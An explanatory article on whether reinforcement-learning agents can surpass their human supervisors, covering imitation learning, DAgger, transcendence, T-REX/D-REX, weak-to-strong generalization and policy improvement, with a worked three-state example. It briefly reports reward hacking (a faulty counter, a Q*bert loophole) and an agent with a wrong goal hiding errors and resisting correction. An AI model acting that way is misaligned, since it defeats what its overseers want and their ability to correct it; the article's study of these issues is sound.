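# Can a learned agent's policy come to exceed the policy of the human who supervises it?

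## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A person, the supervisor, usually determines the reward, and may also show the agent what to do or grade what it proposes. If everything the agent learns from seems to come from the supervisor, how can the agent end up better than the supervisor?

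There is little doubt that a learned agent's policy can come to exceed that of its human supervisor. *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Scientific American, February 1950) suggested that a computer set up for a fair game of chess might well beat the designer of its program. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) list backgammon, Go, chess and poker among the games in which reinforcement learning has since equalled or exceeded human play. It is harder to say which kinds of training make this possible, and how a supervisor could find out that the agent had overtaken them.

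### States, policies and values

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions for each state, and a rule that gives, for every state and action, the probability of each next state and the reward that comes with it. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A chess position nearly meets this condition if it includes whose move it is and a few facts such as castling rights. A single photograph of a ball in flight does not meet it, because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

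A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, either outright or by giving each action a probability. The supervisor's policy is whatever they would do in the agent's place, even if they could never write it down. It depends on the conditions they act under, so a chess player with an hour for each move has a different policy from the same player with ten seconds. An agent may well exceed one of these policies and fall short of the other.

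After each action the agent receives a reward, which is just a number. The return adds up the rewards of an episode (one run through the task, from start to finish) and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. A low γ makes the agent strongly favor immediate rewards. With γ close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

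*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, gives the usual definitions of two further quantities that are central to the theory. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows a given policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy would choose it, and then follows the policy. "Expected" means averaged over all the chance involved. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is called the advantage of the action, and it measures how much a single departure from the policy raises or lowers the expected return.

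V and Q are both defined for a particular policy, so a state's value depends on how the player acts from then on. People easily forget this, which causes a good deal of confusion about what a supervisor knows.

### The running example

The task below has three states and is small enough to check by hand. The supervisor's policy is to play "left" in state 0, "down" in state 1 and "stop" in state 2. The discount is 0.9, and the last column gives each action's value under that policy.

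| State | Action | Reward | What follows | Q under the supervisor's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 4 | the episode ends | 4 |
| 0 | right | 0 | state 1 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| 1 | down | 2 | the episode ends | 2 |
| 1 | on | 0 | state 2 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| 2 | stop | 1 | the episode ends | 1 |
| 2 | jump | 10 | the episode ends | 10 |

Every action the supervisor takes ends the episode, so the values of the supervisor's policy are just the immediate rewards, which are 4 from state 0, 2 from state 1 and 1 from state 2. The best policy plays "right", "on" and "jump" in those states. We can find its values by working backwards from state 2, which is worth 10. State 1 is one step earlier, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and state 0 is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

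In state 0, the value of "right" depends on the actions that follow it. If the supervisor goes right and then plays as usual, the next action is "down", which gives a reward of 2 one step late, so "right" is worth 1.8. That is 2.2 less than "left", so the supervisor is correct to prefer "left", given their own later habits. For someone who follows "right" with "on" and "jump", "right" is worth 8.1. A supervisor can therefore be right about each step, given how they play, and still get less than half of the value available from state 0.

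The supervisor stops in state 2, although jumping gives ten times the reward. They may never have tried jumping and assume it gives no reward. Or the idea may never have occurred to them, though they would see at once that it was better if somebody proposed it. Their policy is the same in both cases, but the agent can learn different things from them.

### What a supervisor can supply

The simplest thing to give an agent is a demonstration, which is a record of states and the actions the supervisor took in them. Training an agent to reproduce those actions is called imitation learning. In the example, the recorded actions are "left", "down" and "stop". The records contain no rewards and never include "jump", and an agent that copies them perfectly will get 4, 2 and 1, exactly what the supervisor gets. The agent therefore seems to be limited by how well the supervisor acts. Silver and Sutton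 argue that imitation "in isolation" likely cannot reach superhuman ability across many important tasks, because new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside anything that existing human data could contain. They make this claim in a position paper, without a proof, and it applies only to imitation with nothing added.

A supervisor can instead rate the actions an agent proposes, grading each one by the consequences they expect, without waiting to see them. Such a grade is the supervisor's approval. The agent then seems to be limited by how well the supervisor judges, which is a different skill from acting. Many people who cannot cook can tell that a soup needs salt. In state 2, a supervisor who had never thought of jumping may recognise it as the better action when the agent suggests it. The agent then earns 10, whereas demonstrations could not have got it past 1. But a supervisor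 who believes that jumping earns nothing will grade it below "stop", so an agent that follows the grades will stop.

Rating "right" in state 0 is harder still. Its value depends on two later actions, so the supervisor has to foresee both "on" and "jump" to rate it properly. If they assume they will act as usual afterwards, they will correctly calculate a value of 1.8 and rate "right" too low.

Some errors in a supervisor's ratings do no harm. An agent that always takes the top-rated action will choose correctly as long as the right action is rated highest. If the right action is to jump, a supervisor who rates "stop" at 3 and "jump" at 4 will still produce an agent that jumps, even if both ratings are badly wrong.

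The remaining option is to reward outcomes. The supervisor decides which results score and how much, and the agent tries different actions. When it jumps, it receives 10, whatever the supervisor expected to happen. The reward doesn't depend on how the supervisor plays or what they think of individual moves. The limit in this case seems to be how well the reward measures what the supervisor wants.

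A rating is given before the consequences of an agent's action, while an outcome reward is given after them, and a person may supply either. Silver and Sutton use the example of a cake: an expert can read the recipe and predict that the cake will be good, or somebody can eat the cake and report that it was. Only the eater's report depends on what the recipe produced. They call a reward of that kind "grounded" and the expert's forecast "prejudgement". They hold that prejudgement usually limits how well the agent can perform, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues.

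This weakens the puzzle, because "every training signal comes from a person" conflates the scoring rule with the scores. Suppose the rewards in the example are coins in three rooms, and the supervisor contributes only the rule "one point per coin". Ten coins lie on the far side of the jump. The supervisor did not know about them when writing the rule, and the rule does not mention them. The agent learns about them from the room, so it can learn facts the supervisor lacked while being scored by the supervisor's rule.

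Silver and Sutton sketch a more realistic arrangement of this kind. A user asks for help getting fitter, and a reward function combines signals such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's reported satisfaction adjusts the mixture over time. The user therefore decides what matters, and the measurements come from their body. The weakness is that steps taken are only a proxy for fitness, and some ways of raising the count do nothing for health.

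Real systems mix these kinds of supervision. Developers train large language models (the programs behind today's chatbots) on a large amount of human writing, then refine them with expert examples and human preferences between answers. For coding, they also let the model run its code and observe the results. Such an agent has no single limit, because the limit on each behaviour depends on which signal taught it.

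### What "exceeds" means

One policy can be better than another in at least four senses, and these can conflict even in a task with three states. With two actions in each state, the example has eight deterministic policies, and their values are as follows.

| Policy (states 0, 1, 2) | V(0) | V(1) | V(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, down, stop (the supervisor) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| left, down, jump | 4 | 2 | 10 |
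| left, on, stop | 4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| left, on, jump | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| right, down, stop | 1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| right, down, jump | 1.8 | 2 | 10 |
| right, on, stop | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| right, on, jump (the best) | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Under the strictest comparison, a policy exceeds the supervisor's everywhere if its value is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. Three of the seven alternatives meet this definition: "left, down, jump", "left, on, jump" and the best policy. Mathematicians usually use this definition in proofs about policies because it does not depend on where an episode begins.

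In practice, people more often ask how well a policy does from the usual starting states. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures this by averaging the values V(s), weighted by the distribution ρ from which the first state is drawn. If every episode of the example begins in state 0, the average is V(0). "Left, down, jump" exceeds the supervisor everywhere but earns the same 4 from state 0, since an agent that goes left never reaches the room where it has learned to jump. Of the seven alternatives, only the one that changes all three of the supervisor's actions earns more than 4 from state 0.

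"Right, down, jump" is worse than the supervisor's policy in state 0, with 1.8 against 4, but far better in state 2, so neither policy exceeds the other everywhere. If episodes begin in each of the three states equally often, "right, down, jump" averages 4.6 and the supervisor's policy about 2.3. If episodes begin only in states 0 and 2, "right, down, jump" has the higher average only if fewer than about 80 per cent of them begin in state 0. Whether an agent beats its supervisor on average therefore depends partly on where the tester chooses to start the episodes.

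*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes that at least one deterministic policy always has the highest value in every state at the same time. Such a policy does not give up value in state 0 to gain value in state 2, and it also has the highest average value for any choice of ρ. Trade-offs between states arise only when comparing suboptimal policies, which include nearly every policy trained on a large task.

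The "worst case" can mean the value in the worst state. By that measure "right, down, jump" does better than the supervisor (its lowest value is 1.8, the supervisor's is 1), although it does worse in state 0. More often the term means the worst outcome that bad luck or a clever opponent can produce, and a high expected return guarantees nothing about that. Suppose "jump" gives a reward of 12.5 with probability 4/5 and nothing otherwise. The average is still 10, so the values in the table don't change. But from state 0 the best policy now gets nothing in one episode out of five on average, while the supervisor, who goes left, always gets 4. The supervisor's policy is therefore better for someone who needs at least 4 in every episode. Go programs show the same gap in practice, since they are far stronger than people on average but can still lose to an opponent who knows their weaknesses.

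The comparisons so far assume that the measured reward matches what the supervisor wants. The last comparison separates the two, because a policy can rank highest by the measured reward and lowest by what the supervisor wants. Suppose a faulty counter awards the 10 points for jumping, and the supervisor would give the jump 0 if they understood what it involved. By the counter, "right, on, jump" is the best of the eight policies. By what the supervisor wants, it is worth 0 in every state, and none of the other seven is worth less in any state. Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward in a way the supervisor would reject if they understood it. In a milder case, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture many of them and lose the game.

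The discount is also part of the measurement. The long route from state 0 has a discounted return of 10γ², which is more than the 4 from going left only if γ is above roughly 0.63. A supervisor who discounts at γ = 0.6 values the long route at 3.6 and is right to go left. An agent that learned with γ = 0.9 would go right, and would exceed the supervisor only by a standard the supervisor does not hold. Unless a variation changes it, the running example assumes that the rewards and the discount of 0.9 measure exactly what the supervisor wants, which nobody can assume outside toy examples.

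### The question in alignment writing

Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, worried more that agents would surpass their supervisors in pursuit of the wrong goal than that they would fail to surpass them. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed a different design in *Approval directed agents*. He imagined a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not usually have to rate anything, because Arthur only has to predict his ratings.

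In the terms above, Christiano wanted to supervise by rating actions instead of rewarding outcomes, for the sake of safety. If a designer gives an agent slightly the wrong goal, the agent has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. By contrast, if Hugh is merely tired and rates carelessly, Christiano expected Arthur to become lackadaisical and Hugh to notice. An agent that seeks approval one action at a time also doesn't need a complete and correct statement of what its supervisor wants from the whole future, which nobody knows how to write.

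Christiano acknowledged that approval-directed training limits how good an agent's decisions can be. In chess, he remarked, the agent Arthur should play good moves, but he will play the moves that his supervisor Hugh thinks are good, so the quality of his decisions is limited by the ability of the weaker player. A later post, *Learn policies or goals?*, lists the objection others had raised, that approval-directed decisions are never better than the supervisor's judgement and people would ultimately like decisions better than any human can make. Christiano thought there was an answer, which involves giving the supervisor help. If there is none, the training he favoured for its safety would stop at what a human can judge, and anyone who wanted to go further would have to reward outcomes and trust the way they are measured.

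## Whether an imitator can surpass the person it copies

Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, uses the supervisor's demonstrations to train a program to predict the supervisor's action from the state. The training score depends only on how well the program predicts, so the program scores highest when it gives each action exactly the probability with which the supervisor takes it. It then has the supervisor's policy, which is why a perfect copy in the running example earns only what the supervisor does.

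The training score measures how closely a clone's actions match the supervisor's, not how good they are. A clone that jumped in state 2 would score lower, although jumping is the better action. Similarly, one Go program predicted human moves less accurately than a program trained on human games, yet played better. A clone learns only from the supervisor's actions. If it also had the supervisor's action values, it could take one step of policy improvement, and the resulting policy would provably never do worse than perfect imitation.

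### How small errors compound

Any real clone will sometimes pick a different action from the supervisor's. Suppose it does so with probability ε in the states the supervisor visits, and that the task takes T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the clone would make about Tε of them per episode, which is one mistake in a 100-step task with ε = 0.01. But a mistake can take the clone to a state the supervisor never visited. It has no examples for that state, so it is more likely to err again, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. The first mistake comes at any given step with a probability of roughly ε, and on average half the task remains when it happens. The expected number of mistakes in the worst case is therefore about T × ε × T/2.

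Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound that grows with the square of T in this way. Give each step a cost between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost, so that lower is better. Then

J(clone) ≤ J(supervisor) + T²ε

With ε = 0.01, a clone's total cost in a ten-step task exceeds the supervisor's by at most 1. In a 100-step task the limit rises to 100, which is the highest total cost possible, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. These are worst-case figures, and the extra cost is smaller in many tasks, but in some it does grow quadratically with the number of steps.

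If every demonstration in the running example starts in state 0, the only action recorded is "left". A clone that goes right by mistake reaches state 1, for which it has no examples. It might choose "on" and "jump" by chance and collect the 10, but nothing in its training would make it do so again.

The standard fix is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The supervisor first demonstrates the task, and the program trains on those demonstrations. Then the program acts, and the supervisor labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken there. The program retrains on all the labels collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Over a task of T steps, the program's loss now exceeds the supervisor's by about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error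 rate in the states the program itself reaches and u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the supervisor takes over immediately. If the supervisor can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T.

Ross and his colleagues tested this on a racing game, with a human steering a kart around a track it could fall off. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and contained hardly any recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each. In a Mario game, the clone kept getting stuck against obstacles. Its expert, a planning program with access to the game's internal state, had always jumped from further away, so the clone had never seen how to get unstuck.

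DAgger gives the learner the supervisor's corrections to its own mistakes, which plain demonstrations lack. But its bound still measures the learner against the supervisor's performance, and nothing in the method pushes the learner past that. The nearest thing to an exception is a supervisor who improves during training. In *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019) proved that a learner can do well by the final supervisor's standard even though its labels came from earlier, worse supervisors. That learner may surpass the initial supervisor, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to surpass the final one.

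Later research shows that how badly errors compound depends heavily on the kind of action. With discrete actions, such as chess moves, compounding is fairly mild. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) credits work from 2024 with showing that a change in the training loss can remove the penalty for longer tasks. Compounding is much worse with continuous actions, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that is stable on its own. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst-case rate of 2 to the power of the number of steps, or about a thousandfold after ten steps. A robot can reduce this growth by committing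 to several actions at a time ("action chunking"), and the same paper proves that a policy acting on older observations gets exactly the same reduction. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method. All of these methods bring a clone closer to its supervisor's level, but they give it no information about actions better than the supervisor's.

### Averaging out mistakes

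To surpass the person it copies, an imitator needs something that person lacks. If it copies many people, it can draw on the choices of all of them.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether an imitator can surpass the people it copies. Using about a billion human games from the website Lichess, they trained three language-model-style programs to predict the next character of the written game. The programs were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each trained only on games by players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The programs with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had copied. The program with a limit of 1500 did not surpass its sources.

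The first two managed this only at a low sampling temperature. A program of this kind gives every possible move a probability and then draws one at random. Temperature 1 uses the probabilities as they are, and a lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely move. Zhang and his co-authors prove that at temperature 1 the program can't surpass the best member of the group it copies. Copying a group perfectly amounts to picking a random member for each decision, so the expected reward is the average of the members' rewards, which can't exceed the best member's.

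Suppose a position has seven legal moves, and each player plays the best one 40 per cent of the time and each of the other six 10 per cent of the time. The usual way to apply a temperature τ is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so they add up to 1.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% |

Suppose a program imitates a group of players by choosing their most common move. If the players choose the best move 40% of the time and split the other 60% among six different mistakes, the best move is still their most common choice. The program therefore plays it almost every time, although no player in the group finds it even half the time.

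In the chess experiment, the effect on single moves was much smaller. At temperature 0.001, the program trained on players rated up to 1000 chose the move that the chess engine Stockfish ranked first 29.6 per cent of the time, against 22.6 per cent at temperature 1. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, with most of the gain in a small number of positions. That makes sense for weak players, who often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder and don't all blunder in the same place. The ratings are approximate because they come from only 300 games per program, all against Stockfish (elsewhere the paper puts the weakest program's rating at about 1450), but they are far enough above 1000 that this doesn't matter much.

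Zhang and colleagues suggest that the program trained on players rated up to 1500 failed because those players differ from 2000-rated players in more than random errors, whereas a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors. Consistent with this explanation, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the stronger players' games. However, this evidence comes from only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game, where positions almost never repeat.

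The same paper proves that an imitator can surpass even a single expert, if the expert knows the best action and makes uniformly random mistakes. Suppose the supervisor in the running example jumps on 60 per cent of visits to state 2 and stops on the rest, earning 6.4 on average. A clone at a very low temperature earns 10 because it always jumps, which requires no knowledge that the supervisor lacks.

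### Mistakes that everyone makes

If the supervisor jumps on only 40 per cent of visits, they earn 4.6 on average, and so does a clone at temperature 1. At a low temperature the clone always stops and earns 1, so the procedure that removed random errors now makes the clone repeat a common error on every visit. If the supervisor never jumps, no temperature will help, because the record contains no jumps. The same holds for a thousand supervisors who all believe that jumping earns nothing, since voting cancels only errors that differ from person to person.

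Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, followed up the chess work by asking what an imitator can do when errors are shared. They invented a world of fictional facts that no language model could have seen before. They then created artificial experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest. The vote worked well when the experts' errors were independent. A small language model trained on 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20 per cent of the facts, answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

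In reality, as the paper points out, people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. An imitator can still do better than any of its sources if the people who know a subject write more about it than the people who don't. With two experts, the imitator can surpass both only if whichever expert is better on a question tends to supply more of the data on it. Abreu and her colleagues tested this with experts who knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts but mostly wrote about what they knew. With enough of these experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects.

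The same effect can occur in the running example. One supervisor would play "right, on, stop", which earns 0.81 from state 0, and another would play "left, down, jump", which earns 4. If the first demonstrates only in states 0 and 1 and the second only in state 2, a clone of the combined record plays "right, on, jump" and earns 8.1, more than either supervisor would earn alone, even without a low temperature. If the supervisors swapped states, the clone would play "left, down, stop" and earn 4, the same as the better supervisor.

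Abreu and colleagues also tried questions that none of their experts could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, but neither alone could give the birthplace of the company's founder. A model with a billion parameters answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, while simple guessing shortcuts got 20 per cent. The model got over 60 per cent when it could write down the intermediate step first. So a model can combine knowledge that no single source had combined, although not very reliably in this test.

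These results refute the simple claim that an imitator can never beat the best person it copies. They do little to refute Silver and Sutton's narrower claim about new theorems and scientific breakthroughs. Every fact in the composed answers was already known to somebody, and the paper says that its framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. The chess paper likewise states that its results are not evidence of solutions a human expert could not devise.

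### Learning what the demonstrator was aiming at

A supervisor who acts badly may still have a clear aim. A learner that could infer this aim from poor demonstrations could pursue it better than the supervisor did. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by inferring a reward function from behaviour. But the usual methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so poor demonstrations lead to the wrong reward. In state 2, these methods would infer that the supervisor values stopping.

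T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) presented in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, adds a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a reward and adds the rewards up over a demonstration. If the totals for demonstrations i and j are Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the predicted probability that j is the better one is

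P(j better than i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

For example, if the network's predicted rewards total 1 for one demonstration and 3 for another, the second has an 88 per cent probability of ranking higher. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the ranking. An agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the network's output as its reward. If faster walks always rank above slower ones, the network may learn to reward speed and give a still higher reward to a walk faster than any in the demonstrations.

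Brown and his co-authors report that the resulting policies often scored more than twice as well as the best demonstration, on simulated robots and Atari video games. This is strong evidence that extrapolation can work, but the ranking was unusually accurate. In the robot tests, the demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent at successive stages of its training, and the researchers ranked them by their true scores, whereas a human supervisor would have to rank them by judgment. They report, however, that the method tolerates considerable error in the ranking.

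T-REX therefore does more than imitate, because the learner has the supervisor's judgement as well as their actions, and it can practise. If one recorded run in the example contains an accidental jump, and the supervisor sees the result and ranks that run first, the learner can find out that jumping is good even though the supervisor never jumps on purpose. If the supervisor misjudges the jump, the learner will learn that mistake too.

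The same group soon removed the need for a human ranking. In D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) describe in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, the program first clones the demonstrator and then adds increasing amounts of random action to the clone. It assumes that noisier runs are worse, ranks them accordingly and applies T-REX to the result. The paper also gives a condition that guarantees success:

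best possible return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e/(1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and d measures how far the learned policy's behaviour differs from that of the best policy. In the running example the left-hand side is 8.1 − 4 = 4.1, and 1 − γ is 0.1. Even if d is zero, the condition holds only if every estimated reward is within about 0.2 of the true one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner with larger errors may still succeed. It shows that a poor demonstrator is easier to beat, and that errors in the learned reward matter more when future rewards are weighted more heavily.

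D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The demonstrators were again partly trained agents, and the reported scores come from the best of three training runs, so they overstate the method's typical performance. On the robot task Hopper, it averaged 2,072 against a best demonstration of 1,168, but with a standard deviation of about 1,570. In Pong, it did much worse than the demonstrator. In Q\*bert, it scored over 22,000 points against 850 by using a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Whether that counts as surpassing the demonstrator depends on whether the goal was to score points or to play the game properly.

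The running example suggests that automatic ranking doesn't get around shared errors. A policy that acts at random in all three states earns about 3.6 on average from state 0, against the clone's 4, so the assumption that random action is worse holds. But jumps occur only in the noisy runs, so the learned reward is likely to penalize jumping. If episodes start in state 2, random action raises the average from 1 to 5.5, and the ranking is reversed. D-REX can correct a demonstrator who pursues the right things clumsily, but it can't easily correct one who avoids the best action every time, because it treats departures from the demonstrator's habits as mistakes.

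Later work has narrowed the claims somewhat. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) retested T-REX with the better demonstrations removed. T-REX still beat the best remaining ones in a simple pole-balancing task and did exceptionally well on one simulated robot, but a newer method tended to hold up better on other tasks. In a lunar landing game, the standard imitation methods the paper compared seemed unable to learn at all from demonstrations by people, whose errors are less regular than those of a half-trained program.

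*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers a competent person who knows what to do but cannot physically demonstrate the robot's best behaviour. Its method learns a measure of progress towards the goal from the states in the demonstrations, ignoring the actions, and the robot then looks for faster ways to make progress. The paper says that T-REX and D-REX assume the data already contain near-optimal behaviour. That assumption is hard to reconcile with policies that doubled the best demonstration's score, unless the good behaviour was scattered in pieces across many poor runs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) examines the underlying question of how many different rewards remain compatible with the evidence when the demonstrator may be wrong by a stated amount.

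### A weak teacher and a strong student

A learner can also bring its own knowledge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this using a small language model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained the small model on a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, which had already learned a great deal from pre-training on a large body of text, on those labels, including the mistaken ones. They also trained the larger model on the correct labels to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor.

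The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − weak supervisor's score)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the same student trained on correct labels 90 per cent, the student has recovered half of the gap. A share of zero means that the student did no better than its supervisor. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al.) found that strong students consistently beat their weak supervisors, but that simple training on the weak labels fell well short of recovering the whole gap. With an added training term that favoured the student's own confident answers, GPT-4 often came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, even though its supervisor was only at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker model than either.

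Researchers have since tried to explain the gain and to control it. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that weak-to-strong generalization occurs in a neural network model, treating scarce and abundant data separately, and adds tests on images of handwritten digits. Two papers from May 2026, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, seek an explanation in what the student learned before it was trained on the weak labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, so that a developer could use the weak labels only for the others. The classifier was trained on one set of science questions and worked to some degree on other subjects and difficulties, including school mathematics.

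The student's earlier knowledge helps only if the labels don't overwrite it, and that depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If the supervisor mislabels a random tenth of the examples, no simple rule predicts which ones, so the correct answer is the easiest thing for the student to learn. If the supervisor instead marks every long answer as correct, the student can learn that simple rule perfectly, and a stronger student will learn it more easily.

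## One step of improvement on the supervisor's policy

If a clone also knew the supervisor's action values, it could take the action with the highest value in each state instead of copying the supervisor. This would be one step of policy improvement, and the resulting policy would be at least as good as the supervisor's in every state.

### The policy improvement theorem

Let π be the supervisor's policy, with values V and Q, and let π′ be the new policy, with values V′. *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021), a set of notes on the field's standard textbook, states the theorem for deterministic policies. If

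Q(s, π′(s)) ≥ V(s) in every state s,

then

V′(s) ≥ V(s) in every state s.

Wherever the first inequality is strict, the second is strict too. The condition only requires checking what happens when the new policy chooses one action and the supervisor then takes over again, but the conclusion applies to switching to the new policy for good. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q meets the condition, because the supervisor's own action has a Q of V(s) and the highest Q can't be lower.

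The proof hands control to the new policy one step at a time. If the new policy acts once and the supervisor then takes over, the expected return is at least V(s), by the condition. Now let the new policy take the second action too. The condition also holds in whatever state the first action led to, so this costs nothing. The same goes for the third action, and so on. Write s₁, s₂, … for the states the new policy reaches and E for the average over chance:

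V(s) ≤ E[r₀ + γV(s₁)]

≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂)]

≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃)] ≤ …

After n steps, the term for the supervisor's play has a factor of γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving only the return of the new policy. Flemming (2024), in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, gives proofs in this area that the textbook omits.

In the running example, the actions with the highest Q in states 0, 1 and 2 are "left" (4 against 1.8), "down" (2 against 0.9) and "jump" (10 against 1). Only the action in state 2 differs from the supervisor's. The value of state 2 rises from 1 to 10, but an episode that begins in state 0 still earns 4. The theorem guarantees only that the new policy is no worse in any state, so there may be no gain from the state where episodes usually start. The agent chooses "right" only if it repeats the step using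 the values of its new policy instead of the supervisor's.

### How much error the step tolerates

An agent will rarely know Q exactly. To see what errors cost, it helps to have an equation for the difference between two policies instead of an inequality. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved one that is now known as the performance difference lemma. It uses the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), again under the supervisor's policy:

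V′(s₀) − V(s₀) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …]

The states and actions on the right-hand side come from the new policy. So the total gain is the discounted sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions, each measured as if the supervisor took over right after that action.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the proof in a few lines. On average, each advantage equals the reward at that step, plus γ times the supervisor's value of the next state, minus the supervisor's value of the current state. In the discounted sum, the value of every later state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves only the new policy's discounted rewards and −V(s₀).

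The best policy in the running example illustrates the lemma. Under the supervisor's values, its moves "right", "on" and "jump" have advantages of −2.2, −1.1 and +9. Their discounted sum is −2.2 − 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 9 = 4.1, which is the difference between 8.1 and 4. Two of the three moves are therefore mistakes by the supervisor's own values. One step of improvement with exact values never makes a move with a negative advantage, so it can't find this route.

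Now suppose every estimate of Q is within e of the truth. The agent takes the action that looks best. That action may really be worth e less than its estimate, and the supervisor's action e more, so the agent's choice can be worse than the supervisor's by at most 2e. The lemma adds up these losses over the episode, 2e + γ2e + γ²2e + …, which gives

V′(s) ≥ V(s) − 2e/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the new policy may be worse than the supervisor's by up to 20 times the error in Q. Kakade and Langford quote the same bound in terms of errors in the state values. An error of ε in the next state's value becomes an error of γε in Q, so the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

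The worst case can occur with a machine that gives a reward of 1 or 0.8 at every step, forever, depending on which button the player presses. The supervisor always presses the better button, for a value of 10. Pressing the worse button once and the better one from then on has a value of 9.8. If the agent estimates both values at 9.9, each estimate is off by only 0.1, but the tie means the agent may choose the worse button at every step. Its policy then has a value of 8, a loss of 2, which is 20 times the error in each estimate.

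Errors do less harm in the running example. In state 2, both estimates would have to be wrong by 4.5 before "stop" looked as good as "jump". In state 1, errors of 0.6 could make "on" look better than "down", but that mistake would help the agent, because it now jumps in state 2 and "on" is therefore worth 9.

Kakade and Langford wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on the single worst estimate. In their method, conservative policy iteration, the agent follows the new policy with a small probability α at each step and the old one otherwise. If the new policy has a positive advantage on average over the states the old policy visits, a small enough α guarantees a gain.

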